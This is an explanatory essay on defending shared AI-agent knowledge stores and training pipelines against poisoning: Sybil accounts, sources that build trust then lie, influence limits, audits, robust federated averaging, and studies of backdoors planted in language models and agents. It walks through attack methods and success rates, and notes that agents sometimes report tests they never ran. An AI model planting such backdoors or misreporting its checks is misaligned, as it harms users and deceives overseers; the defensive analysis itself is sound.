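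A network can partly solve this problem by attaching the record to the owner and dividing the owner's voting power among its agents. In the hundred-agent example, the store would verify a hundred owners once, and further copies would add no votes. The 60 fake accounts would share one vote unless the attacker could register 41 organisations that looked independent. This remedy stops a hobbyist more easily than a company that can afford to set up shell firms. It also gives a business with a thousand useful agents the same vote as an individual with one. A single careless agent can also damage the record that all the owner's agents share.

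Another remedy, which MiniRep uses in a milder form, is to count all agents that run on the same model family as one group. This reduces the harm from shared mistakes but protects only weakly against Sybil identities. Suppose the 40 honest agents use four model families, with ten agents in each, and the attacker splits its 60 accounts evenly among them. The fake accounts then outnumber the honest ones by 15 to 10 in every family, and the attacker wins all four votes.

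An attacker needs only ordinary access to four models to get around a rule that counts model families, and the rule discards useful evidence from honest agents. If ten agents use the same model but test a note on ten different machines, they have made ten observations, but the network would count only one. The network would also have to know which model each agent runs on, and owners can misstate this.

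## Can a source with a good record slip in harmful entries?

Restricting new accounts makes an established one more valuable to an attacker. An agent with a score of 0.96 ranks high in searches and usually skips the checks that newcomers face. Its owner can write true notes for months and then start lying, or lie only about one obscure library. An honest agent with a good record can also do harm by repeating a false note from an agent with a poor record.

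### How many checks reveal a change

Suppose a normal source is right in 95% of its entries, and we want to know whether one source has dropped to 50%. A false entry has a probability of 0.5 if the source has dropped and 0.05 if it has not, so it multiplies the odds of a drop by 10. A correct entry multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53.

If the source really is right only half the time, correct and false entries are equally common, and each pair multiplies the odds by about 5.3. Statisticians measure this progress with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average amount that one check adds to the natural logarithm of the odds. It equals half of ln 5.3, or 0.83. Starting from even odds, the network reaches 100 to 1 after about

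ln 100 ÷ 0.83 = 4.6 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 6 checked entries.

A drop to 90% is much harder to detect, because each false entry only doubles the odds that the drop has happened, and one entry in ten is false.

| New accuracy | Average gain per check | Checks needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 33 |
| 90% | 0.021 | 220 |
| 94.5% | 0.00026 | 18,000 |

These figures assume reliable tests and a starting estimate of 50% for the chance of a drop. If only one source in a hundred ever turns bad, the network needs about twice as many checks.

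The last row describes a source that tells one deliberate lie in every 200 entries, which is enough to do harm if the lie is about how to restore a hospital's backups. An honest source would make about ten mistakes in 200 entries, give or take three, so one more would not stand out. Even if the network tested everything the source wrote, it would need 18,000 entries to be confident that something was wrong.

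### Sources that earn trust and then turn

The arithmetic also holds only if the network evaluates recent entries separately. An ordinary Beta score combines them with the old ones. A source with 98 correct notes out of 100 scores 0.97, and after six lies in a row it still scores 0.92. It would take 96 in a row to bring the score down to 0.5.

A few sources with good records can outvote a larger honest group. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, while three with high reputations agree on a wrong one. If the three have a past accuracy of 99% and the seven have 85%, log-odds voting gives the wrong answer a total weight of 13.8 and the right one 12.1.

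The MiniRep experiments included agents that built a reputation and then lied on every later task, and groups that built a reputation before only some of their members lied. With ten agents running on a mix of models, MiniRep, which also checks each agent's current answer, beat all seven rival methods on mathematics problems under all 28 combinations of attack and attacker placement. Across all four team line-ups, it beat every rival in 84 of 112 cases.

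*DART*, the blockchain-based system, took two rounds to isolate an agent that corrupted all its work, but 20 rounds to isolate one that corrupted 60%. An ideal test would need only about four checks for the second agent. The gap between four checks and 20 rounds may arise partly because agents do not receive a task in every round.

The patient attacker was honest only during the warm-up questions. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case because they assumed the attacker knew which questions those were.

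### Faster forgetting and heavier penalties

One remedy is to forget old results faster, but this also erases bad ones. With Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor of 0.9, a source that gives 25 bad results and then behaves well has a score above 0.5 again after six good ones. A poisoner can therefore alternate between short runs of lies and true notes. Cairn's simulation, which detected 95% of the agents that turned bad, had the same weakness, since their bad ratings also faded.

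*DynaTrust* (2026) defends against sleeper agents, which behave well until something activates them. It uses a Beta score in which negative feedback counts for much more than positive feedback. One confirmed malicious action can therefore ruin an agent's reputation, and regaining it takes a long series of good results.

A heavier penalty works better for dangerous actions than for false notes. Suppose every false note counts as 20 bad results. A source with 98 correct notes out of 100 under the old rule would fall from 0.97 to 0.81 after one more false note under the new one. But an honest source that is right 95% of the time makes one mistake for every 19 correct notes, so its score would settle near 19 ÷ (19 + 20), or 0.49. The network could lower its cut-off to match, but an honest source that made two mistakes in quick succession would still look like one that had turned malicious. *DynaTrust*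 reserves its sharpest penalty for confirmed unsafe behaviour, whereas a wrong default value doesn't show whether its author meant to deceive.

### Lies on rare subjects

An agent can lie about one subject from the start and still keep a good record. For example, if an agent writes ten notes on each of 50 subjects, and only the ten on one little-used library are false, its overall accuracy is 98%, the same as that of the honest agents in the shared store. A random test of 20 of its notes has about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong. Even if the test finds one false note, it looks like an ordinary mistake.

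The store would do better to spread its tests across subjects. If it tests one note in each of the 50 subjects, it is certain to find a false one, and a second test on the same subject will also fail. An agent with the same number of errors spread evenly across its subjects would almost never fail both tests. An honest agent with an outdated manual could also fail both, but the store should withhold the agent's notes on that subject in either case.

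Keeping a separate score for each subject applies the same idea, as long as a source cannot carry over trust from easy subjects. Xia and Wang try to prevent this by requiring at least one direct result in the subject, and they also tested how an attacker might get around that rule. An agent that deliberately accepted one failure on a phone task needed 64 successes on easy note-taking tasks before it again received all the phone tasks. After two or more failures, 64 successes were not enough.

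That attacker had no ability at phone tasks, so its direct results could only be failures. A poisoner who knows a library well can write one true note about it, pass the check and then lie. The rule therefore protects better against incompetent agents than against dishonest ones. Requiring several direct results would slow the attack, but it would also keep out honest specialists with only one or two notes to contribute.

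Abedini and colleagues mention an attacker that wants to influence only specific decisions outside the topics of the warm-up questions. They did not test such an attacker, but suggest that exposing it would require more advanced analysis. If it writes only one false note on a subject, no record can reveal the lie beforehand, so somebody has to check the note itself.

### Influence that a source has to earn

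The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007, caps the harm a source can do at roughly the amount of good it has already done, rather than trying to identify liars. Their paper, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describes it for websites that predict which items a user will like. A shared store could use it to predict whether a note is correct.

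Each source has an amount of credit. When it rates a note, the network moves its prediction only part of the way towards the value it would adopt if it fully trusted the source:

influence = credit, up to a maximum of 1

new prediction = old prediction + influence × (fully trusted prediction − old prediction).

After a test shows whether the note was correct (1) or false (0), the network updates the credit:

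new credit = old credit + error before the rating − error after the rating.

The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, as in a Brier score. Suppose a newcomer starts with a credit of 0.01 and approves a note that the network gives a 50% chance of being correct. If the newcomer had full influence, this approval would raise the prediction to 90%. With an influence of 0.01, it raises the prediction only to 50.4%. If the note proves correct, the error falls from 0.250 to 0.246 and the newcomer's credit rises to 0.014. Credit grows faster as influence grows, and the newcomer has full influence after 15 helpful ratings like this one.

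Suppose the source then lies by rejecting a correct note, which moves the prediction from 50% to 10%. This raises the error by 0.56 and lowers the source's credit from 1.06 to 0.50. A second lie of the same kind adds only 0.24 to the error, and a third adds 0.11.

A rating can never add more to the error than the source's influence, which never exceeds the source's credit, so credit cannot fall below zero. A source's total harm can therefore exceed its total good by at most its starting credit. To limit the net damage from n fake accounts to c, the network gives each account a starting credit of c ÷ n. In the example, starting credits of 0.01 limit the net damage from 100 fake accounts to 1. The guarantee requires some technical assumptions about the attack, but it does not require a majority of honest sources.

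Fake accounts also gain little by agreeing with one another. A source earns credit only for improving the prediction, so an account that repeats the network's current prediction earns nothing.

The drawback is that the network ignores much of what honest newcomers tell it. Resnick and Sami measure this lost information by how much it would have improved the network's predictions. They proved in 2007 that the total lost from each honest source grows at most in proportion to log(n ÷ c). In 2008 they proved that any system with the same guarantee must lose an amount of that order in the worst case, because the network can't tell an informed source from a random guesser until it has seen many of their ratings. In the example, protecting against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 requires a starting credit of 0.0001, and an honest source then needs 29 helpful ratings instead of 15 to reach full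 influence. Since the loss keeps growing with n, no useful system can resist an unlimited number of fake accounts.

The guarantee covers only the balance of good and harm, so a source can still spend all its credit on one disastrous lie. It also treats all errors alike, but a network could change this by estimating the possible harm h of each note and multiplying every change in error by h. The influence would then be

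influence = credit ÷ h, up to a maximum of 1.

With h = 0.001 for trivial notes and h = 1 for the most dangerous ones, a newcomer with a credit of 0.01 would have full influence on trivial notes at once but only 1% influence on the most dangerous ones. If each helpful rating of a trivial note earned 0.00024 credit, the newcomer would need more than 4,000 of them to gain full influence on the most dangerous notes. The same limit on net damage would apply, with damage measured in harm. This change makes it harder to build trust on trivial notes and then abuse it on dangerous ones, but it depends on estimating the harm correctly before anyone follows the advice.

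The influence limiter also needs a test result for every rating that earns or loses credit, and it counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker could therefore submit a rating that does little harm by itself but causes the network to misinterpret later ones.

*Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) develops a related method that accounts for such delayed attacks. Each source has a budget and in effect bets part of it on its advice, so honest sources' budgets tend to grow exponentially from a small start. The method limits how far the network can fall behind an ideal one that knows which sources are honest. However, this limit applies when the network learns the exact probabilities behind each result. For a technical note, the network would need to know the share of all machines on which the advice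 works, but a normal test shows only whether it worked on one.

### Random audits

A network that cannot test every note can test some at random. Suppose the shared store tests 10% of new notes before publishing them, and the tests are reliable. A single false note has a 90% chance of getting through. The chance of catching at least one of ten false notes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and it reaches 90% with 22 false notes. On average, nine false notes get through before the first is caught.

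Audits can still deter an attacker who values its record. If each published lie earns the attacker an amount g and getting caught costs it a loss L, lying stops paying when

0.1 × L > 0.9 × g.

The loss therefore has to be more than nine times the gain from one lie. If the attacker can easily replace its account, the loss is small and the audit rate has to be much higher. A poisoner who needs to publish only one lie may not care about losing the account afterwards.

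Sources must also be unable to predict which entries the network will test. When Abedini and colleagues updated their scores during the real questions, they used a random fifth of the questions so that attackers could not prepare for them. Random checks can still be slow to detect a change. If a source's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the network would need 220 checks to detect it. If it audited 10% of the source's notes, the source would have to write about 2,200 notes before the network had made that many checks.

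An author whose note fails an audit may have made an honest mistake. In the hundred-agent store, an audit of 100 random notes would find about three false ones, two of them honest mistakes. The store can then test more notes from the same author on the same subject. This quickly exposes the hundredth agent, whose notes are all false, but finds nothing more against a source that lied only once.

### High-stakes entries

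The store should test every entry that could do serious damage, whatever its author's reputation. Suppose a note about deleting old backups would cause $1 million of damage if it were false, and testing it in an isolated copy of the system costs $50. If 2% of the author's notes are wrong, publishing the note untested has an expected cost of $20,000. Even if only one in a thousand is wrong, the expected cost is $1,000, still 20 times the price of the test. The test is therefore justified even if the author only makes honest mistakes.

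The store still has to identify which notes are dangerous. A command that deletes files is easy to flag, but a note that changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 300 could look trivial and still bring down a payment system. An attacker also has a reason to make a dangerous note look routine.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that human reviewers who receive too many approval requests start to accept them without looking. A short label such as "Update customer record" can also hide a direct change to a live database. Reviewers therefore need few enough entries to read each one properly, and they need to see the actual command.

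### Bad data from trusted agents

An honest agent can make a false claim look reliable by repeating it. Suppose the malicious hundredth agent has a score of 0.18, and an honest agent with a score of 0.96 repeats one of its false notes without testing it. The store then ranks the note as the work of a reliable source. If scores are read as probabilities, even an exact copy of the note is at most 18% likely to be true.

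Nguyen and colleagues describe how agents lose the information needed to notice a harmful entry when they hand over work. One agent may record that a payment amount came from a user, but pass on only the number. The next agent cannot tell whether the amount came from a user, a web page or another agent's guess, so bad data introduced early can travel through the system without a visible origin. A generative model proposed the threats in their survey and experts reviewed them, so the survey is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

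If the link to the original note survives, the store can treat a copied claim differently from a tested one. A claim that the honest agent only repeated would keep the score of its original author. If the agent successfully tested the advice on its own machine, the claim would gain support. The store would have to check that the test took place, because agents sometimes report tests they did not run.

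When a copied note fails, the store also needs a rule for which agents lose reputation. If all the blame falls on the honest agent that copied it, a poisoner can damage good agents by getting them to repeat its lies. But if copying carries no penalty, a poisoner can publish a lie from a new account and repeat it from a trusted one without hurting the trusted account's record. A reasonable compromise is to penalize the original author most and give a smaller penalty to any agent that repeated the note without testing it. If one trusted agent keeps repeating false notes from new accounts, the small penalties add up, and the pattern is visible in the links.

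The store can avoid part of this problem by requiring a runnable test with each note and rerunning the test itself. Xia and Wang point out that when a program has verified a result, it does not matter who passed it on. But the test has to be able to fail when the advice is wrong. If it checks only whether the program starts, the hundredth agent's nonexistent setting could pass.

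## What changes when contributions are used to train a model?

Once a model has trained on a note, nobody can find and delete it inside the model as they could in a shared store. The training software slightly changes the model's parameters to make each batch of documents more probable, and every batch changes the same parameters. After many such changes, the hundredth agent's false setting survives only as tiny differences in numbers that also hold everything else the model has learned. A developer can delete the note from the training files, but the model may go on recommending the setting.

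A reputation score therefore has to be applied earlier when notes are used for training, because it can only influence whether the developer uses a note and how heavily. In a store, a falling score can push a note down the search results at any time.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), then the largest test of how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each pairing a trigger phrase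 with random text. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the phrase appears in its input, then produces gibberish.

One hundred documents were too few to poison any of the models, but 250 were enough at every size. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. The researchers trained 72 models, with three runs of each set-up, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

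The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and fairly harmless. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more dangerous behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether any backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that commercial models go through.

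### Backdoors that survive clean training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a far more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer when the request contained a certain kind of ordinary file path.

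Each agent had 32 attempts at every test request. The largest agent ran the program at least once on 92.7% of the requests, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent did so on only 10.5%. Vulnerability rose with size for both triggers, although even the largest model is small by commercial standards.

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the program. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% for the largest size after pretraining.

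This backdoor took many more poisoned documents than the gibberish did. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 with the rare trigger, the largest agent ran the program on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full 0.1% rate, or roughly 500,000 documents. The number of documents attackers need seems to depend heavily on the behaviour they want to plant, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

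Clean training also fails to remove some backdoors that attackers plant later, during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of one such backdoor from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After subsequent reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, the backdoor still worked 44% and 55% of the time, respectively.

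### A fixed count and an average score

If an attacker needs about 250 poisoned documents regardless of the collection's size, it can bring its measured accuracy as close to 100% as it wants by also contributing enough true documents.

| Documents from the source | Poisoned documents | Accuracy if the rest are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 250 | 90% |
| 12,500 | 250 | 98% |
| 250,000 | 250 | 99.9% |

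The honest agents in the shared store are right 98% of the time, so a source that contributes 12,500 documents could include all 250 poisoned ones and still match that accuracy. An attacker could also spread them across 50 accounts, each contributing 250 documents with five poisoned, and every account would still be 98% accurate.

The hundredth agent's ten false notes would probably be too few to plant a backdoor like the one that produced gibberish. But 25 such agents would have enough between them, even if honest agents contributed a million notes, by the study's measure.

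Random audits have the same weakness if their size is fixed. A sample of 1,000 documents from a collection of 10 million has only a 2.5% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents. Auditing 1% of the collection would raise this chance to 92%, but it would require 100,000 tests, and the tester would still have to recognise a poisoned document on sight.

Provenance records make finding a single poisoned document more useful, because the developer can then drop everything from the same source before training starts. Limiting the number of documents from each source would also help. With a limit of 50, an attacker would need at least five separate identities to contribute 250 documents, though the developer would also discard most of the work of the busiest honest sources.

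Anthropic argues that attackers mainly struggle to get any chosen material into a company's training data, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Developers can also inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. An open knowledge network removes much of the difficulty of getting material in, because it invites strangers to contribute.

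### Federated learning and robust averages

In federated learning, the developer cannot inspect the data, because participants send the server only their updates, which are changes to the model's parameters. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) notes that Google has used federated learning to predict the next word on Android keyboards and more than ten drug companies have used it in a joint search for new medicines.

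If the server simply averages the updates in each round of training, one participant can shift the average by any amount. Suppose four honest participants send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a parameter, and an attacker sends −50. The average is about −9.2, so the parameter moves a long way in the wrong direction.

The trimmed mean, a rule from 2018, prevents this by treating each parameter separately. The server sorts the five values, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest, where k must be at least the number of attackers. With k = 1, the server discards −50 and 1.2, and the other three average 1.0. The rule works only if attackers make up less than half of the participants.

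FLTrust, the method that Cao and colleagues designed, can withstand a hostile majority because it compares every update with a trusted one. The developer first collects a small, clean dataset, which may need only about 100 examples. In each round, the server trains the current model on this dataset to get an update of its own. It then gives each participant

trust score = cos θ, or 0 if cos θ is negative,

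where θ is the angle between the participant's update and the server's. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular or opposed. The server rescales all the updates to the length of its own, so that nobody gains influence by sending huge numbers, and averages them with the trust scores as weights.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). Participant A sends (2, 0), participant B sends (3, 4) and an attacker sends (−10, 0). Their cosines with the server's update are 1, 0.6 and −1, so the attacker gets no weight. After rescaling to the length of the server's update, A's update is (1, 0) and B's is (0.6, 0.8), and the weighted average is (0.85, 0.30).

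On a test with handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4% under every attack tested, including one designed against it and carried out by 60% of the participants. With Krum, an older rule that adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, the error rate rose from 10% to 90% under an attack designed for it. Like EigenTrust with well-chosen seeds, FLTrust has the advantage of starting from something the attackers do not control. But its clean dataset has to resemble the participants' data reasonably well.

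The attack designed against FLTrust also tried to raise the overall error rate, which is easier to resist than an attempt to change the model subtly. An update of (1, 0.2), for example, has a trust score of 0.98 but still moves the second parameter a little in every round.

### Small pushes in the same direction

Honest updates vary from round to round because each participant trains on a random handful of its own examples. An attacker can hide a small push within this variation and repeat it thousands of times. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this attack defeats every rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, which includes the trimmed mean and Krum. However long the training lasts, the model can be left with an error at least proportional to

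share of attackers × variance of the honest updates.

A rule that keeps no record of earlier updates cannot detect that the unusually low value always comes from the same participant, because each set of updates looks ordinary on its own.

The remedy is for participants to send a running average, known as momentum, instead of their latest update:

new average = (1 − β) × latest update + β × old average.

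Suppose honest updates to a parameter average 1 with a standard deviation of 10, and an attacker always sends −4. That is half a standard deviation below the honest mean, so it doesn't stand out. With running averages at β = 0.99, the random variation largely cancels out over a few hundred rounds, and the standard deviation of the honest averages falls to about 0.7. The attacker's average is still 5 below the honest mean, but that is now seven standard deviations, so the trimmed mean can discard it. The attacker can lie about its running average, but it must make its push much smaller to avoid standing out.

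Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with their own rule, centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result, pulls any contribution more than a set distance away back to that distance, and then averages. In image recognition tests with 25 participants, momentum generally improved every robust rule, and centred clipping did best in almost every test. The method's guarantee assumes that the same participants are hostile throughout. If attackers could change places with honest participants in every round, no rule could remove the error, so this defence depends on registered identities, as a reputation score does.

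A running average of updates isn't quite a reputation score, which would record a judgment of each update. If a server averaged FLTrust's trust scores over time, the participant who always sends (1, 0.2) would have an excellent reputation of 0.98, because the server would have failed to detect the push each time it scored an update. To detect it, the server needs a history of the updates themselves. Karimireddy and colleagues mention several earlier schemes that weight participants by reputation but object that these rely on participants to report correct statistics.

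### Unusual but honest data

All of these rules limit the influence of updates that differ from the rest, including those from honest participants with rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this without any attackers. They trained a model on handwritten digits, with one digit making up half of the examples, a second digit a quarter, and so on. Krum and two rules based on medians learned only the two most common digits and reached only 75% accuracy, because they favour the middle of the updates and those for rare digits are far from it. The trimmed mean and centred clipping also learned the rare digits.

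Using participants' past updates could make this problem worse. For example, a children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals would have patients who differ from the others' in the same way every month. Its updates would push the model in a consistent direction, and momentum would make this as visible as an attack. The guarantee for momentum assumes that all participants draw on the same kind of data, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe differences between participants as an open challenge.

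FLTrust could also wrongly exclude the hospital's update. If the server's clean dataset has no data from children, the hospital's update might be perpendicular to the server's and get a score of zero. A reputation built on such scores would then keep excluding the hospital because of one gap in the reference data.

An attacker can imitate the updates of a participant with rare data, so the server can't tell the two apart from their updates alone. It could check whether the hospital's updates improve predictions for real children, using cases from a party it trusts. Greedy merging similarly keeps a model only if it raises the team's accuracy. Someone has to collect evidence on the rare subject itself, as with notes on a little-used library.

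### Correct answers that carry poison

Most robust averaging rules date from before 2021, and researchers tested them mainly on small image models. More recent systems let participants exchange text, which is far smaller than a list of billions of changes. In decentralised reinforcement learning, models on different machines answer questions and share their answers. A program rewards correct answers, and each participant trains its own model to produce more like them.

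*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested an attack on such a system with one malicious participant in four. The attacker gave correct final answers but added unwanted material to them. Because the reward applies to the whole answer, the honest models learned the addition along with the solution. The paper also tested two defences. A word check rejects any answer containing a word that the shared model would not have ranked among its 50 most likely choices, and a judge model checks each answer for errors and irrelevant material.

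| What the attacker added | Effect on the honest models | Word check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| An unneeded code library | In over 50% of programs | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A sum such as 2 + 2 = 5 | In about 90% of the relevant answers | Failed | Worked after about 50 rounds |
| Needless length | Answers more than doubled in length | Failed | Failed |

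An accuracy score would not have caught this attacker, because its final answers were correct, and would have ranked it above honest participants who made mistakes. When contributions become training data, a check has to cover everything the model will learn from, which is much more than the final answer.

The judge also rejected about a quarter of correct, honest solutions, but accepted less than 4% of answers with the planted phrase or the false sum. A participant's record over many answers could therefore be a more reliable guide than a single verdict. Out of ten answers, an honest participant would have seven or eight accepted, while this attacker would usually have none. However, Blagoev and colleagues did not test a reputation score, and an attacker that poisoned only one answer in ten would be much harder to spot. They also chose not to discard answers with unusual rewards, because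 a model still learning a task improves by copying the few unusual answers that succeed.

A very small share of malicious participants had little effect when everyone answered the same questions. But when participants chose their own questions, the false-sum attack hardly weakened as that share fell, because the attacker's questions received no honest answers. An attacker who writes the only notes on a library has the same advantage.

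A single developer that generates all the answers itself avoids this problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as essentially robust to poisoned human preferences under central control, because the developer uses no outside ratings.

### Removing poison after the source is caught

If a developer trains a model on a source's documents and later discovers that the source was malicious, the thorough remedy is to retrain the model without them. For a large model, this can cost as much as the original training. Machine unlearning is intended as a cheaper alternative that adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen those documents.

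Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. None consistently matched retraining the model without those examples.

How well the poison's effects could be removed depended on the attack. In one test, poison reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method usually failed when the poison targeted particular images or phrases. Another method, meant to reverse what the model learned from the poison, left the classifier guessing at random. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied widely with the type of attack. The language model in the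 tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues had only 355 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones do, so there is more to undo. They also move the parameters in a direction almost perpendicular to the changes that clean data produces, so further training on clean data improves the model in other respects without undoing the damage.

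Retraining works only if the developer finds enough of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that any poisoned examples left in the data can restore the backdoor. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer found half of them, the other 250 would be enough to make a new model produce gibberish. *Potion*'s unlearning method works from a partial list of the poisoned examples, and its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *Delta-Influence* (2024) finds the poison behind a bad answer using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output.

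Provenance records can make the list more complete, because they also include the malicious source's documents that no test flagged. A developer who removes everything from that source loses some true documents, but most of these can probably be replaced.

In federated learning, the server has no documents to remove. It can instead restore a copy of the model saved before the malicious participant joined and repeat the later rounds without that participant. The honest participants then have to train again too, because they calculated their old updates from a poisoned model.

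A network can avoid some of this expense by keeping new entries in its store for a few months before anyone trains on them. Agents would have time to try the advice, and notes from a source whose score collapsed in that time would never be used for training. The delay works for false settings that agents test, but it does little against documents that plant a backdoor, which may mislead nobody until after training. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to defend against backdoors in agents by checking commands before they run, since the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was.

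## What do open networks now in operation rely on?

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories and simulations, but four networks already in operation show what designers choose when they have real users. Mozilla.ai's cq relies mainly on human reviewers, and the skill marketplace ClawHub relies mainly on malware scanners. X's Community Notes looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, and Bittensor gives the most influence to whoever has staked the most money.

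### How cq is meant to work

cq stores what coding agents learn as knowledge units. Each unit states what happened, why it matters and what to do about it, with tags for the subject and programming language. Mozilla.ai described the intended cycle when it announced the project in *cq* (2026). An agent searches the store before it starts unfamiliar work, and proposes a unit when it discovers something new. Other agents confirm units that worked for them and flag those that are out of date.

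The design in Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* has three tiers. The local tier is a private store on one machine, the remote tier is a store for one organisation's agents, and the global commons is for everyone. A person has to approve each unit before it moves up a tier. In *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, Wilson (2026) treats each move as a nomination, so an organisation keeps its own copy of a unit even if reviewers reject it for the commons. Reviewers can also merge similar nominations from several organisations into a single, more general unit.

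The published *Schema* assigns a confidence score to each unit rather than to its author. A new unit starts at 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, within limits of 0 and 1. Five confirmations can therefore raise the hundredth agent's false note to 1, even if nobody tested it.

This score is not an estimate of how often the advice works. If a share p of all reports are confirmations, the average change per report is

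0.1 × p − 0.15 × (1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is above 0.6. Advice that works on 70% of machines and advice that works on 99% would both drift towards 1.0, whereas a Beta score would settle near 0.7 for one and 0.99 for the other. A nonexistent setting that programs silently ignore could easily pass the 60% mark.

The full design tries to distinguish independent confirmations from copies. It gives more weight to a unit that three agents from three independent organisations have confirmed than to one with 800 confirmations from two organisations. It also records the model family behind each confirmation and shows the breakdown to agents that retrieve the unit. If nobody confirms a unit for 90 days, its confidence starts to fall. This helps remove advice about old software, but a correct unit about a little-used library would lose confidence too, because few agents need it.

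An agent earns reputation when others independently confirm its units. But Mozilla.ai says that "Reputation does not reduce scrutiny", so every unit gets the same review whoever proposed it. A source therefore can't build up a good record and then use it to get a false unit past review. The frozen trust scores that Abedini and colleagues tested allowed this, which was their main weakness. In Mozilla.ai's system, the record is mainly for tracing a unit to the people and organisation behind it.

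Equal scrutiny gives reviewers more work with every proposal. To manage this, Wilson would let experienced contributors become reviewers and take the role away from those whose approved units other members often flag. Reputation would then determine who can review, so a patient attacker could try to become a reviewer instead.

Wilson also acknowledges that reviewers can judge whether a unit looks correct, general and safe, but can't reproduce the conditions on the machine where the agent made its observation. A reviewer would catch a strange recommendation more easily than a plausible setting that doesn't exist. Automatic filters for private data and injected instructions would miss that setting too.

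Another of Wilson's objections to relying on staked deposits is that a rich company could treat lost deposits as an advertising cost and keep adding units that promote its own product. Mozilla.ai calls this "pay to pollute". Stakes could still count, but less than independent confirmation and human review.

Wilson also suggests making new claims hard to submit and confirmations easy, and flagging anyone who supplies a disproportionate share of the units on one subject. However, easy confirmations help an attacker with many accounts unless the network can tell which organisations are really separate. The volume check would also flag an honest expert who had written most of the units on an obscure library.

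### What cq runs today

Much of this design is not in operation. Mozilla.ai opened a hosted service in May 2026, but its announcement, *cq exchange*, stated that outsiders could not yet nominate or add units to the commons. In late November, the project's *Introduction* still listed community nominations as a future feature.

| Part of the design | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proposing, confirming and flagging units | In operation, with a confidence score for each unit |
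| Private and organisational stores | In operation, with human review before a proposed unit becomes available from the remote store |
| Global commons | Agents can read it, but only Mozilla.ai adds units |
| Confirmations by organisation and model family | No standard field |
| Decay after 90 days | No standard field |
| Reputation of authors | No standard field, only an optional author name |

The standard cq message for confirming a unit contains only the unit's identifier. A server can identify the account that sent it, because writing requires a key, and developers can add their own fields. But cq programs have no agreed way to exchange the information that would show whether five confirmations are independent. The published formula ranks search results only by how well the subject, language, framework and pattern match, not by confidence or the author's record.

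Wilson planned four stages, and the read-only commons is the third. The fourth would add outside contributors together with identity checks and reputation scores. So far, cq has kept outsiders' false units out of the commons by not letting outsiders contribute. That is a sensible way to start, but it leaves the anti-poisoning design untested against outside contributors, the case that matters most.

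### Malicious skills on ClawHub

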